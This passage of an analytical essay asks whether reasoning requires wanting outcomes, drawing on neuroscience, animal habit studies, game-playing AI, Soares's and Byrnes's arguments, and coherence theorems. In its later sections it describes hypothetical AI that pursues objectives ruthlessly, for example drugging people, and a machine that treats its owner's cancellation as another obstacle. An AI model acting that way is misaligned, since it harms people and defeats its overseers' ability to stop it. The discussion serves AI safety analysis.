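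*Valence & Beliefs* applies this to problem-solving. A man who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it keeps the thought of the open coconut in mind while he looks for a plan that would end there. He likes that thought, which makes the search appealing enough to continue. But an engineer trying to think of ways her new product could fail tends to give up early, because the thought of failure is unpleasant. Companies sometimes ask a separate team to look for the flaws, because that team can enjoy finding them.

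If Byrnes is right, people rank their thoughts partly by how much they like what the thoughts are about, which is the mistake that Hay and colleagues found in the Go programs. For the engineer, looking for a fatal flaw could have a very high value of computation, because finding one would change her decision. Her wish for the product to succeed makes her reason worse. A theorem prover has no such wish, and searching for a counterexample would be no harder for it than searching for a proof. Human thinking is good evidence that evaluation and outcome preferences can occur together, but it also suggests that the preferences can impair reasoning.

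Byrnes thinks desire affects beliefs indirectly, by influencing what a person looks at and how long they think about it. But the brain corrects its beliefs when its predictions fail, so someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty. He also admits that a favourable rating, or positive valence, doesn't always determine what a person thinks about. A mother whose son has missed his curfew may imagine one disaster after another, though she hates every one of these thoughts. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which anxiety or an itch can capture regardless of valence.

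The psychologist Amitai Shenhav gives feelings an even larger role. According to Hadi's (2026) write-up of one of his talks, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Shenhav thinks people act to reach situations they expect to feel better in, and that goals emerge from this process rather than starting it. For example, a woman listening to a lecture needn't keep renewing a goal of staying until the end. If she thinks of leaving, she imagines how embarrassing it would be and stays. The philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether someone could just describe this process as having the goal of feeling as good as possible, and Shenhav accepted that this was partly right. His theory doesn't start with explicit goals, but the people in it still favour some futures over others, so they have outcome preferences in claim 4's sense.

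### Damasio's patients

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They scored normally on intelligence tests but made bad decisions in their own lives. He proposed that emotional signals from the body, which he called somatic markers, normally steer people away from bad options, and that his patients had lost these signals. If he was right, people can lose something they need to choose well and still reason normally on tests.

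Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara led the development of a card game, the Iowa gambling task, to study the problem in a laboratory. Players take 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
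|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In the original experiments, both groups began by favouring A and B, which pay more on each card. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients kept choosing the bad decks. Bechara's team also measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which changes when people sweat. The healthy players had reactions that the patients largely lacked. The team concluded that unconscious emotional signals had guided healthy players before they knew which decks were good.

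The patients might have been unusually attracted to rewards or indifferent to losses, rather than unable to take the future into account. To test this, Bechara and colleagues changed the game so that the losses came immediately and the rewards came later. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a review, reports that the patients still chose badly. Someone drawn only to large immediate rewards should have done better in this version, so the result suggests that the patients had trouble taking future consequences into account, whether good or bad.

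*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the claim about unconscious signals. Bechara's team had asked players general questions about what they knew and felt. Maia and McClelland instead asked players to rate each deck, explain their ratings and estimate what it would pay. They found that players knew which decks were good much earlier than the first experiment had suggested. If players had that knowledge when they began choosing well, it could explain their choices without bodily signals.

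In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and measured no skin responses. They also argued that emotion could affect whether people act on what they know, because people often know which option is better and still choose the other. Maia and McClelland answered that they had set out only to show that a simpler explanation fitted the behaviour of healthy players, not to disprove Damasio's theory.

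Later experiments have mostly gone against the claim about bodily signals. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' skin responses and asked them what they knew after every ten cards. Most players began to show partial knowledge around the 20th card, but their skin responses before each choice never differed between good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a different task, with payoffs that changed over time, and also found no support for the theory in several tests of skin responses.

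The game may not measure good judgement very well either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found that healthy players often chose deck B, which wins on nine cards out of ten but loses money overall. Players who answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from B, about as many as from either of the good decks, and only 14 from A. They seemed to care more about how often they won than about their final total. If healthy people do this, a patient's preference for the bad decks is harder to interpret.

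Damage to this area can even improve decisions. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied MJ, a man whose head injury had damaged the area on both sides of his brain. He returned to his job and kept it, but he can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu. In the experiment, he picked one of two coloured squares, each with a 30% or 70% chance of winning, then chose how much to bet. The chances switched from time to time. He won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy participants, who averaged about £14. He didn't pick the winning square significantly more often, but he bet more when his choice was likely to win. Healthy participants tended to repeat their previous bet size even when it was no longer sensible, and MJ did this less.

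MJ is a single case, and the researchers did not test why he has so much trouble with menus. In the experiment, they gave him a standard of success, two options and a short list of possible bets. A menu has many dishes and no correct answer, and the diner has to decide when more thought is no longer worthwhile. Half an hour is a long time to spend on getting a slightly better lunch, so part of his difficulty may be knowing when to stop.

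The patients' test scores support the view that understanding and wanting are separable, since people can keep most of their ability to solve set problems after serious damage to their decision-making. But an intelligence test supplies a task aim and a time limit, which the prover needed to rank its lemmas. The patients' troubles in ordinary life support the other side's suspicion that open-ended problems need more than this. They don't show that what's missing is an outcome preference, because the patients still have preferences. MJ's mood and motivation are normal, and he still wants lunch. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, asked such patients to make repeated choices between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Their choices varied more than other people's but were consistent with transitive preferences,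 meaning that someone who preferred chocolate bar A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

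## Is instinct free of goals, and is deliberate thought guided by them?

### The wasp and the beaver

A female digger wasp stings a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes in to check the nest. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved the cricket a few inches away during one of these checks. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went down to check the nest again. He repeated this forty times, and she never skipped the check. But when he tried it on another colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts.

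Later accounts left out the second colony, as Keijzer (2013) recounts in *The Sphex story*. An engineer called Wooldridge retold the story in 1963, apparently from a book that also described an American wasp that broke the routine. He left that wasp out, and philosophers and cognitive scientists repeated his version for decades as evidence that insects are automata. Field studies have given mixed results. Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps, up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time, ten broke the routine, and the other nine gave up looking for the prey or failed to finish for other reasons.

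The repetition may also be less foolish than it looks. Some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the nest, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. Wasps that are rigid in this routine can also be flexible in other tasks. Keijzer describes a species that repeated the routine up to twenty times, yet looks after several nests at once. It adjusts how many caterpillars it brings to each nest after a single inspection of how far the larva has grown and how much food is left.

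*The Road to Wanting* compares the wasp with a beaver, which may see a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. If the first twigs it fetches are rotten and break, it can look for a different kind. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are speculating, and experiments by the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson are some evidence against this account. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, young beavers Wilsson had raised in isolation built nearly perfect dams at their first attempt. In still water they didn't build until he played them a recording of running water, and then they built on top of the loudspeaker. They did the same on a dry concrete floor. When he gave them a clear pipe that was silently draining water, they ignored it and covered the speaker.

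A beaver could still choose its twigs intelligently even if a noise determines when and where it builds. *Activity of beavers as an ecological factor that affects the benthos*, a study of a Polish river, gives safety as the main motive for building and the sound of water as a trigger only in specific cases.

Instinct is a fixed response to a cue, whereas deliberation is a search for a response that will achieve a result. A habit works like an instinct, except that the animal acquired it by practice. The wasp and the beaver both seem to combine fixed responses with some searching, and we can't tell just by watching them which parts of their behavior are fixed and which come from searching.

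### Spoiling the rat's food

Psychologists have a test for this. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then take the lever away. They give one group some pellets and then inject the rats with a drug that makes them sick, so they develop a disgust for the pellets. A second group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days, so these rats don't connect the two. The experimenters then put the lever back and count the presses. Pressing delivers no pellets at this stage, because a rat that received one could learn directly that pressing now brings food it finds disgusting.

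A rat that presses less than the second group has combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are disgusting. Adams and Dickinson used the method in the early 1980s, and Adams found that after moderate training, rats press less once the food has been spoiled. He also found that after extensive training they keep pressing, although they would refuse the pellet if offered it. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports the first half of this pattern in mice trained to press for a flavoured drink. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just had 45 minutes' access to that flavour than when they had just had access to another.

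Repetition alone doesn't make a habit, however. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a tone was playing. In the usual set-up, with no tone, about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit. With a 30-second tone, the rats were still sensitive to spoiled food after about 1,054. Only half of the tones had led to a pellet, and when Bouton's team made every tone lead to one, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their actions once the reward is predictable. That would make sense for a thinker with limited time, since there is little point in reconsidering an action that always works.

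Habits are not permanent either. An unexpected reward or a move to different surroundings can make the rat sensitive to the value of the food again, so Bouton concludes that habit learning inhibits goal-direction without erasing it. The same lever press can therefore depend on the food's value at some times and not at others.

### People who keep pressing

Giving people habits in the laboratory has proved much harder. In a well-known experiment, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they were sick of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people trained for three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to reproduce this difference, including de Wit, Kindt and colleagues' *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), which reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

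Some researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the snack. These people might have been saving it for later, hoping to do well in the experiment, or bored. The new study therefore used money instead of food and turned one of the two outcomes into a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The extra training made no difference, and most of the students stopped working for the outcome that now lost them money. Those who appeared to be acting from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

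If a rat stops pressing, it must have taken the value of the food into account, but if it carries on, it may be acting from habit or the experimenter may have failed to spoil the food. The same problem would arise with a machine, because a system that ignored a change of aim might have no representation of the aim or might not have understood that the aim had changed.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the old, practised response when they had to respond very quickly, but chose correctly when they had longer to prepare. The habit seems to be available first, and deliberation corrects it if there is time.

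### Two ways to store what works

Computer scientists draw this distinction more exactly. A model-free learner stores a number for how well each action has worked in each situation. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and uses this to work out the best action when it has to act.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* applies the two methods to the rat in a computer simulation. Pressing the lever and then entering the food tray earns a reward of 1. Poisoning the food changes the reward to −1. A model-based rat follows the chain from lever to tray to pellet, finds −1 at the end and avoids the lever.

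A model-free rat has only the number for pressing, which training has brought close to 1. Poisoning the food away from the lever doesn't change that number, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. If pressing brought poisoned pellets, and each one moved the number a tenth of the way towards −1, it would fall from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.62, and would drop below zero only after the seventh pellet. In the real test no pellets come, so each press moves the number towards 0. The rat slows down, but no faster than a rat whose food was never poisoned, which is why the experimenters need a second group of such rats for comparison.

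The model-free number takes little computation to use but goes out of date easily. The model-based calculation takes longer, but it takes new information about the food into account immediately. An animal with both could rely on the stored number where conditions are stable and calculate where they aren't. People's fast habits and slower corrections fit this account, though they don't prove that brains store anything like these numbers. Older theories describe a habit as a link between a situation and a response, with no value attached to the response.

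### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws a broader version of the line in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. His two categories are direct optimisation, which searches afresh for each problem, and amortised optimisation, which relies on a learned mapping. If x is the problem and y is the answer, a direct optimiser calculates

y = the candidate with the highest score(x, candidate)

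An amortised optimiser does its main work in advance. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights φ of a network f so as to minimise

the average error between f(x; φ) and the recorded solution, over all the examples

After that, the answer to a new problem is just y = f(x; φ). The score has disappeared from the calculation.

Millidge's standard example of direct optimisation is tree search. A chess program searches through its possible moves, the possible replies, its next moves, and so on, then picks the move that leads to the best result. With more time, it can search further ahead. His standard example of amortised optimisation is a trained neural network, which takes a position and produces a move after a fixed amount of calculation.

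"Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Suppose a search takes ten minutes per problem, while a network takes 1,000 hours to build and then one second per answer. The network saves time overall after about 6,000 problems. Millidge adds that the two methods would give different answers even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would produce the best estimate of the kind of solution found in its examples. He argues that a perfect predictor of today's internet, if asked for a textbook from the year 2100, would write what people today would guess such a book contains.

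Model-based planning is a kind of direct optimisation, and model-free learning is a kind of amortised optimisation. But Millidge's category of amortised optimisation also includes networks that learn from examples without a reward, as a base model does when it learns to predict text. He thinks people use both methods, acting automatically when a task is familiar and planning when it is new and they have the energy.

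### Go and chess without search

Programmers can measure what search adds to a board-game program by switching it off. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a network that suggested promising moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a tree search that used those suggestions and estimates. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero against earlier versions of AlphaGo and against its own network playing alone.

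| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win ten games for every one the opponent wins. The 2,130-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and its own network corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one. Yet the network alone was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten a professional two years earlier, and that program used search.

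The network got so good by learning from the search. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and after each game an algorithm adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won. The next search then started from better suggestions. This avoids the limit in Millidge's textbook example, because the solutions in the training set kept improving. The network is also something like a habit that began as deliberation, since it learned its suggestions from earlier searches.

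In 2024 another DeepMind team, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, took the same idea further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They used the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, to rate the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, and trained a network on about 15 billion of these ratings. To play, the network estimated the chance of winning after each legal move and chose the move with the highest estimate, without calculating the opponent's possible replies. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level.

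The network did not search, but every number it learned from came from Stockfish's searches. Its quick judgements therefore contained a stored evaluation, a forecast of whether it would win. It also rated its options, so it met the requirement in claim 2 that a reasoner evaluate its thoughts, although it looked only one move ahead.

In positions that were already won, the network could give several moves an estimated chance of winning close to 100%. Because it didn't remember its previous moves, it would switch between these plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in some of these positions. The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299, partly because people tend to resign when they are losing badly and programs play on. An estimate of 100% was accurate for Stockfish, which would go on to deliver checkmate, but the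 network had copied Stockfish's estimates without its ability to finish the game. So a system can estimate its chance of winning very well and still fail to pursue the win from one move to the next.

Later work found that a network can look ahead without a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When they interfered with the activity on the squares of those future moves, the network chose its current move much less well. Millidge had suggested that training an amortised optimiser might produce a direct one inside it, though he thought a network with a fixed amount of calculation per answer would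 have trouble searching far. Two turns is a short way to look ahead, but the result shows that a system without a search program may still do something like planning.

### When a language model answers at once

A language model that answers immediately is an amortised optimiser, at least on the surface. It produces each piece of text in one pass through its weights, and nobody has written a search procedure for it to follow. A model that writes out a chain of thought first can use the text as a notepad to propose an answer, find a fault in it and try something else, as the reasoning model did with the pencil and the coffee bean in the earlier riddle. Millidge calls this a very basic form of direct optimisation.

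Explicit criteria guide some deliberate reasoning, but not all of it. A model solving a sudoku can check each attempt against the rule that no row may contain the same digit twice. A model drafting a letter of condolence may judge its second draft better than its first without any rule in the prompt for comparing them. That judgement comes from the weights in a single pass, as a quick answer does. Even writing "let me check that" might be a habit learned from text in which people check things, and the check might not change the answer. Long reasoning therefore combines learned responses, which the model uses to propose and judge steps, with written text that connects those steps. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) deliberately combined the two by training a language model to write out a search tree for a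 board game before choosing its move.

An experimenter could adapt the spoiled-food test by asking a model for the best move in noughts and crosses, then telling it that the aim is now to lose. If the model still blocks its opponent's line, it is repeating a practised response. If it blocks when it has to answer at once but not when it can reason first, it resembles the people who fell back on habit only when hurried.

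However, a quick answer can also adapt to a new aim. The taxi network described earlier chose each turn in a single pass, and its choices varied with the destination because the destination was part of its input. It had learned from a great many journeys how to respond to each combination of place and destination. Language models have learned from text in which people want all sorts of things, so a prompt that states an unusual aim may produce a suitable answer without deliberation. How far this extends depends on how well the model generalises from its examples. A direct optimiser given a new scoring rule doesn't have that limit, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

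### Does instinct have no goal?

Instinct arguably has no goal if nothing in it represents one. On the oldest account of habit, this is true of an overtrained rat pressing a lever. Its habit links the lever to pressing, and the food pellet plays no part. The rat still has a goal in another sense, since it is hungry and would eat something else if it could, but hunger doesn't select this particular response.

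The model-free account already makes the conclusion less secure, because on that account the habit includes a number that records how well pressing has turned out. This number is a trace of a goal, but it doesn't include what the goal was. It would be the same for food, water or the company of another rat, so it can't make the rat stop pressing when the food goes bad.

The 2024 chess network is a clear counterexample to the idea that instinct is free of goals. It picks moves by comparing numbers that represent the chance of winning. The taxi network is another counterexample, because its goal compass encodes the direction of the destination. Neither network used a search program. If we know that a machine works by trained instinct, we know that it doesn't search, but not whether it represents an aim.

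Instinct may not be free of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares count a thermostat's behaviour as wantlike, although nothing in it represents a comfortable house. If wantlike behaviour is enough for a goal, an instinct could have one without representing it. The wasp's routine gets crickets into burrows despite many ordinary mishaps, and natural selection favoured it for doing so. On this view, the forty repetitions show the routine's limits rather than the lack of a goal. The disagreement is more about the meaning of "goal" than about the wasp. The relevant test for claim 4, that a general reasoner must have outcome preferences, is whether the system would find another way to get the same result when the usual way fails. Wasps in Fabre's second colony did this at least once, but those in his first did not.

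### Deliberating with someone else's aim

Deliberation needs an aim, because a search has to score its results against something. But the aim need not be the searching system's own. Programmers wrote the rules that defined a win for AlphaGo Zero, and its search would have run the same way if the rules had given the win to the player with less territory. Similarly, the user chooses the destination for a route planner.

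People can also reason towards aims they don't share. A solicitor can spend a week working out the best defence for a client she dislikes, and may privately hope that he loses. She reasons towards his acquittal. Her own wishes, to be paid and to do her job properly, explain only why she took the case, but they can still affect her work. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues worried about this in the snack experiments, where people were supposed to be working for food but may have been trying to please the experimenter. Nobody has been able to study a person who deliberates with borrowed aims and has none of their own, so the evidence that this is possible comes from the game-playing programs, and only within their games.

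In a system that combines search with trained instinct, changing the goal of the search doesn't change the instinct. Suppose a programmer told the finished AlphaGo Zero to lose, by reversing the score at the end of the game and changing nothing else. The search would now look for defeats, but the network would still suggest the moves that used to win, and its estimates of who was ahead would also need to be reversed. The programmer could do that with a minus sign. The suggestions would be harder to fix, because a list of good moves doesn't show which of the hundreds of others is worst. Until someone retrained it, the program would waste much of its time on the wrong branches.

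A language model that reasons about a user's problem is in a similar position. The user supplies the aim, and the model's weights supply the ideas it considers, after training that rewarded some kinds of answer and not others. The user's aim can direct the search without much influencing which ideas come up first. A reasoner can therefore be biased towards old aims even while it is really pursuing a new one, and the bias will be hardest to notice when the new aim is vague. This doesn't give the model an outcome preference, any more than AlphaGo Zero's suggested moves would amount to a wish to win. AlphaGo Zero had an easy aim to work with, since the rules of Go define winning exactly and a game is over in a few hundred moves.

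## Does solving hard, long problems require wanting an outcome?

Developing a new drug can take ten years, and many of the problems along the way are unexpected. A supplier goes bankrupt, or a compound that cured mice makes people ill. A successful team keeps finding another way to the same result. In 2023 Soares argued that an AI system would have to do this too, and that a system that does it wants the result, at least as far as its behaviour goes. If he is right, and if this kind of wanting is an outcome preference, then claim 4 is true of any reasoner that can carry out long projects.

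### Steering round obstacles

Soares's argument depends on how big a complete plan would be. Suppose a biologist looking for a cure runs 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. If she wrote the whole plan in advance, she would need a branch for every possible sequence of results, about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) in total. If she waits for each result before choosing the next experiment, she makes only 20 choices. But then a set of instructions can't replace her, because the project needs something that can look at any result, including one nobody foresaw, and work out what would now bring the cure closer.

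Soares concludes that a system that reliably gets results in a large and unpredictable world must keep returning to some target despite obstacles. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", because it concerns what the system does, not what it feels. When he wrote, language models were poor at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything, which he considered more or less the same fact. He did not claim that a system must want what its developers trained it to achieve. A model trained to finish engineering projects might pursue some other goal that finishing projects happens to serve.

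Yudkowsky and Soares find support for this in evolution. *The Road to Wanting* contrasts a rock rolling down a mountain with an imaginary object that changes course whenever a ravine would trap it. Only the object that avoids ravines behaves as if it wants to reach the bottom. They argue that natural selection keeps producing this kind of steering because it works against more obstacles than a fixed routine does, and that even a little of it helps. If planning were useless to anything less clever than a person, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy. Training, like natural selection, keeps whatever works, so they expect it to produce the same kind of steering in machines.

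Evolution is good evidence that flexible steering is useful, but weaker evidence that lasting preferences are useful. An animal has to keep finding food throughout its life without anyone assigning it the task, so it would starve if it permanently lost interest in food after one meal. Training that rewards finished proofs or working code favours systems that steer well until the task is done, and what they would do afterwards may not affect their score.

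### Advice without desire

Soares's critics replied that working out how to get something is different from wanting it. For example, a program might advise the manager of a reservoir. She asks how to fill it before summer, and when a pump breaks, she describes the problem and asks again. The program adjusts its advice to each setback, so the reservoir still fills. If the next manager asks how to drain it, the program will advise on that just as well. The managers and the program together steer the water level for months, but only the managers prefer one level to another.

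Soares could answer that the manager and the program together want a full reservoir. The same would be true of a program that asked itself the question every morning and operated the pumps. But in this sense of "want", anyone can change what the system wants by changing the question. The critics think the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on a kind of wanting that users can't easily change and that gives a system a reason to deceive its testers. Soares's argument doesn't show that long projects require this kind of wanting.

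His defenders have a better point about people. A novelist can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but she still wants something, which is to finish her thriller. The defenders also doubt that limiting a system to advice makes much difference to how it thinks. To design a working fusion power station, it would still have to foresee what could go wrong and change the design accordingly, so most of the steering toward a working station would happen in its own calculations.

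That is probably true, and it means a good adviser needs consequentialist reasoning. It must choose design features based on what it predicts they will do. But it would be working towards a design that meets the specification, which is a task aim. Similarly, a chess engine can find a way to win against almost any reply, which Soares counts as a small amount of wanting. But it can play well without caring about anything outside the game.

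The difference between a task aim and an outcome preference gets harder to see as tasks get longer. A machine whose only task was to get a drug approved would spend ten years raising money, replacing broken equipment and keeping itself running, much like a machine that wanted the approval for its own sake. The difference would show if the owner cancelled the project. The machine would stop if its task was to work toward approval only as long as the owner wanted it, but if its task was simply to get the drug approved, it might treat the cancellation as another obstacle. This is where Soares's argument comes closest to establishing claim 4.

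Even so, the owner could divide the work up. Each morning she could give the machine a full account of the project so far and ask what to do next. Each task would end when the machine answered, and she would be the one keeping the ten-year project going. That would be slow, and a competitor who let a machine run the whole project might finish first. Competition is a good reason to expect people to build systems with longer-lasting aims, but it doesn't show that the reasoning requires such aims.

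### Money pumps

Another argument for claim 4 starts from consistency. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. It is then three pence poorer with the same apple, and a trader could repeat these swaps until the agent ran out of money. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

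In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents whose preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out circles like this. Such an agent chooses as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the option with the highest average. This is the planner's formula from the discussion of Bostrom's thesis, and the numbers are called a utility function. Coherence arguments apply the theorem to AI. According to these arguments, a very capable system wouldn't keep losing money for nothing, so it would act as if it were maximising a utility function, and would therefore have goals.

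Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and let h stand for everything that happens from beginning to end. Now define

U(h) = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment of h, and 0 otherwise

The robot always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfect maximiser. By the same reasoning, so does the wasp that checked her nest forty times. Even the fruit trader counts as coherent if it is allowed to care about swapping as well as about fruit, because three pence may be a fair price for three enjoyable swaps. Coherence restricts behaviour only if we already assume that the agent cares about certain outcomes, such as which fruit and how much money it ends up with. That assumption is most of what claim 4 was meant to show.

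Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, answered in 2021 that a system with weak, conflicting goals could still develop firm ones as it became more coherent. She accepted that a coherent system needn't have goals in the ordinary sense. But she argued that real systems are likely to start out with inconsistent preferences, some of them about the world, which lead them to keep undoing their own work. Such a system would satisfy its preferences better if it became more consistent, so it has a reason to change in that direction.

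Grace's argument is convincing for a system that already has some preferences about the world. The fruit trader would gain by making its preferences consistent because it cares about fruit, while a weather model would gain nothing. Consistency can also matter within a single task. A theorem prover that kept abandoning lemma A for B, B for C and C for A would waste hours, and the chess network that drifted between winning plans failed to finish its games. Fixing these faults would make each system better at its task, but wouldn't make it care about anything after the proof or the checkmate.

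### Byrnes's two explanations

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) imagines an AI that founds innovative companies and runs them for years, or invents new sciences. Choosing actions at random would be astronomically unlikely to achieve these things, so something has to explain how the AI finds the right ones.

Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. In the first, which he calls consequentialism, the AI has desires about the future, or something equivalent, and searches for actions that would fulfil them. In the second, imitation, developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do, and the system then does it. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, through training on human text, though researchers disagree about how much reward training adds.

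He thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. People went from the Stone Age to a $100 trillion economy with much the same brains and nobody to teach them how. He attributes this to their ability to choose actions for their consequences. He therefore expects any superintelligence to depend on consequentialism, whether developers build it by modifying language models or, as he thinks more likely, by inventing another kind of AI.

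His title refers to his prediction that a search for whatever action best achieves an objective will use any means available. For example, an AI told that it is good for people to be happy might drug them. He acknowledges that evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts. Whether an AI would be ruthless depends on which preferences it has, so the first question is whether it needs any preferences.

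Byrnes also says he is happy for ruthless consequentialist AIs to play chess and design chips, so his "consequentialism" covers both a program that evaluates only board positions and one that has plans for the world. If one of these two explanations must be right, and imitation is not enough, then the AI searches for results and judges what it finds, which is claim 3. Claim 4 requires the further premise that some achievements are impossible for a search that aims only at completing its task.

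### The sealed box

Byrnes comes closer to providing that premise in a discussion below his essay. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks language models as we know them could not make as much scientific and technological progress in that time as people have made since 30,000 BC.

The models would have to keep what they discovered. They could write textbooks and reread them, but he thinks language models cope badly with a large body of new, interconnected ideas that they haven't been trained on. Alternatively, some process could update the weights, but it would need a way to select which ideas to train on. If it accepted whatever seemed right, mistakes would accumulate over the centuries. He concludes that the process would have to select ideas for their consequences, and that the influence of the original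 human text would gradually fade until only this selection shaped the models.

A commenter replied that people invented writing, so a perfect imitation of people would too. If the models in the box made no progress, that would show only that they were poor imitations. The commenter also wondered what competent adults would achieve in the box if they knew how to write but could remember only the past hour. They might invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes, and a language model could take notes too.

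Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after the month, but not the way he changes during it. If the model read the diaries of 1,000 people learning the subject, it would pick up category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but he doubts that it would learn how to make sense of a subject nobody had written about.

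The commenter is right that a perfect imitation of inventive people would be inventive. But inventive people want things, and the imitation would behave as if it did too, so it isn't much help to anyone hoping for a value-free reasoner. The commenter seems to accept this, and suggests only that the imitation might also have human social instincts and so be less ruthless.

Byrnes's argument about selection is harder to answer, but its force depends on the subject. Suppose the models in the box worked only on mathematics. They could use Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and discard any proof it rejected. Lean has no preferences, and it would keep false theorems out indefinitely, but it couldn't determine which theorems were worth proving. The models could start with a list of open problems, but after a thousand years they would need some way of choosing new ones. They might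 look for theorems that shortened many other proofs, which would be a standard for mathematics rather than a preference about the state of the world.

The inhabitants would find it harder to do without such preferences in engineering or medicine. A test can show whether an idea worked only after someone has decided that a bridge should stand up or that a patient should recover. People outside the box could provide these purposes in advance, but probably not for inventions nobody had yet imagined.

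### The proofs of 2026

In the months after Byrnes wrote his essay, AI systems proved many theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are a good test of his view that language models can't get far beyond human knowledge.

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026, and the company announced the result eight days later in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how waves focus and implies that very sharp focusing can last only briefly. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and settles two other central conjectures. The key to the proof was an auxiliary equation constructed for it, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for the Chinese news site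 DoNews.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), explains it with a dial wired to a row of switches. Each group of at most d switches adds a fixed amount to the dial when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. If v measures how much the reading varies, the conjecture is that flipping at least one of the switches changes the reading, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are. It follows that an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more looks at the input than a quantum computer to answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

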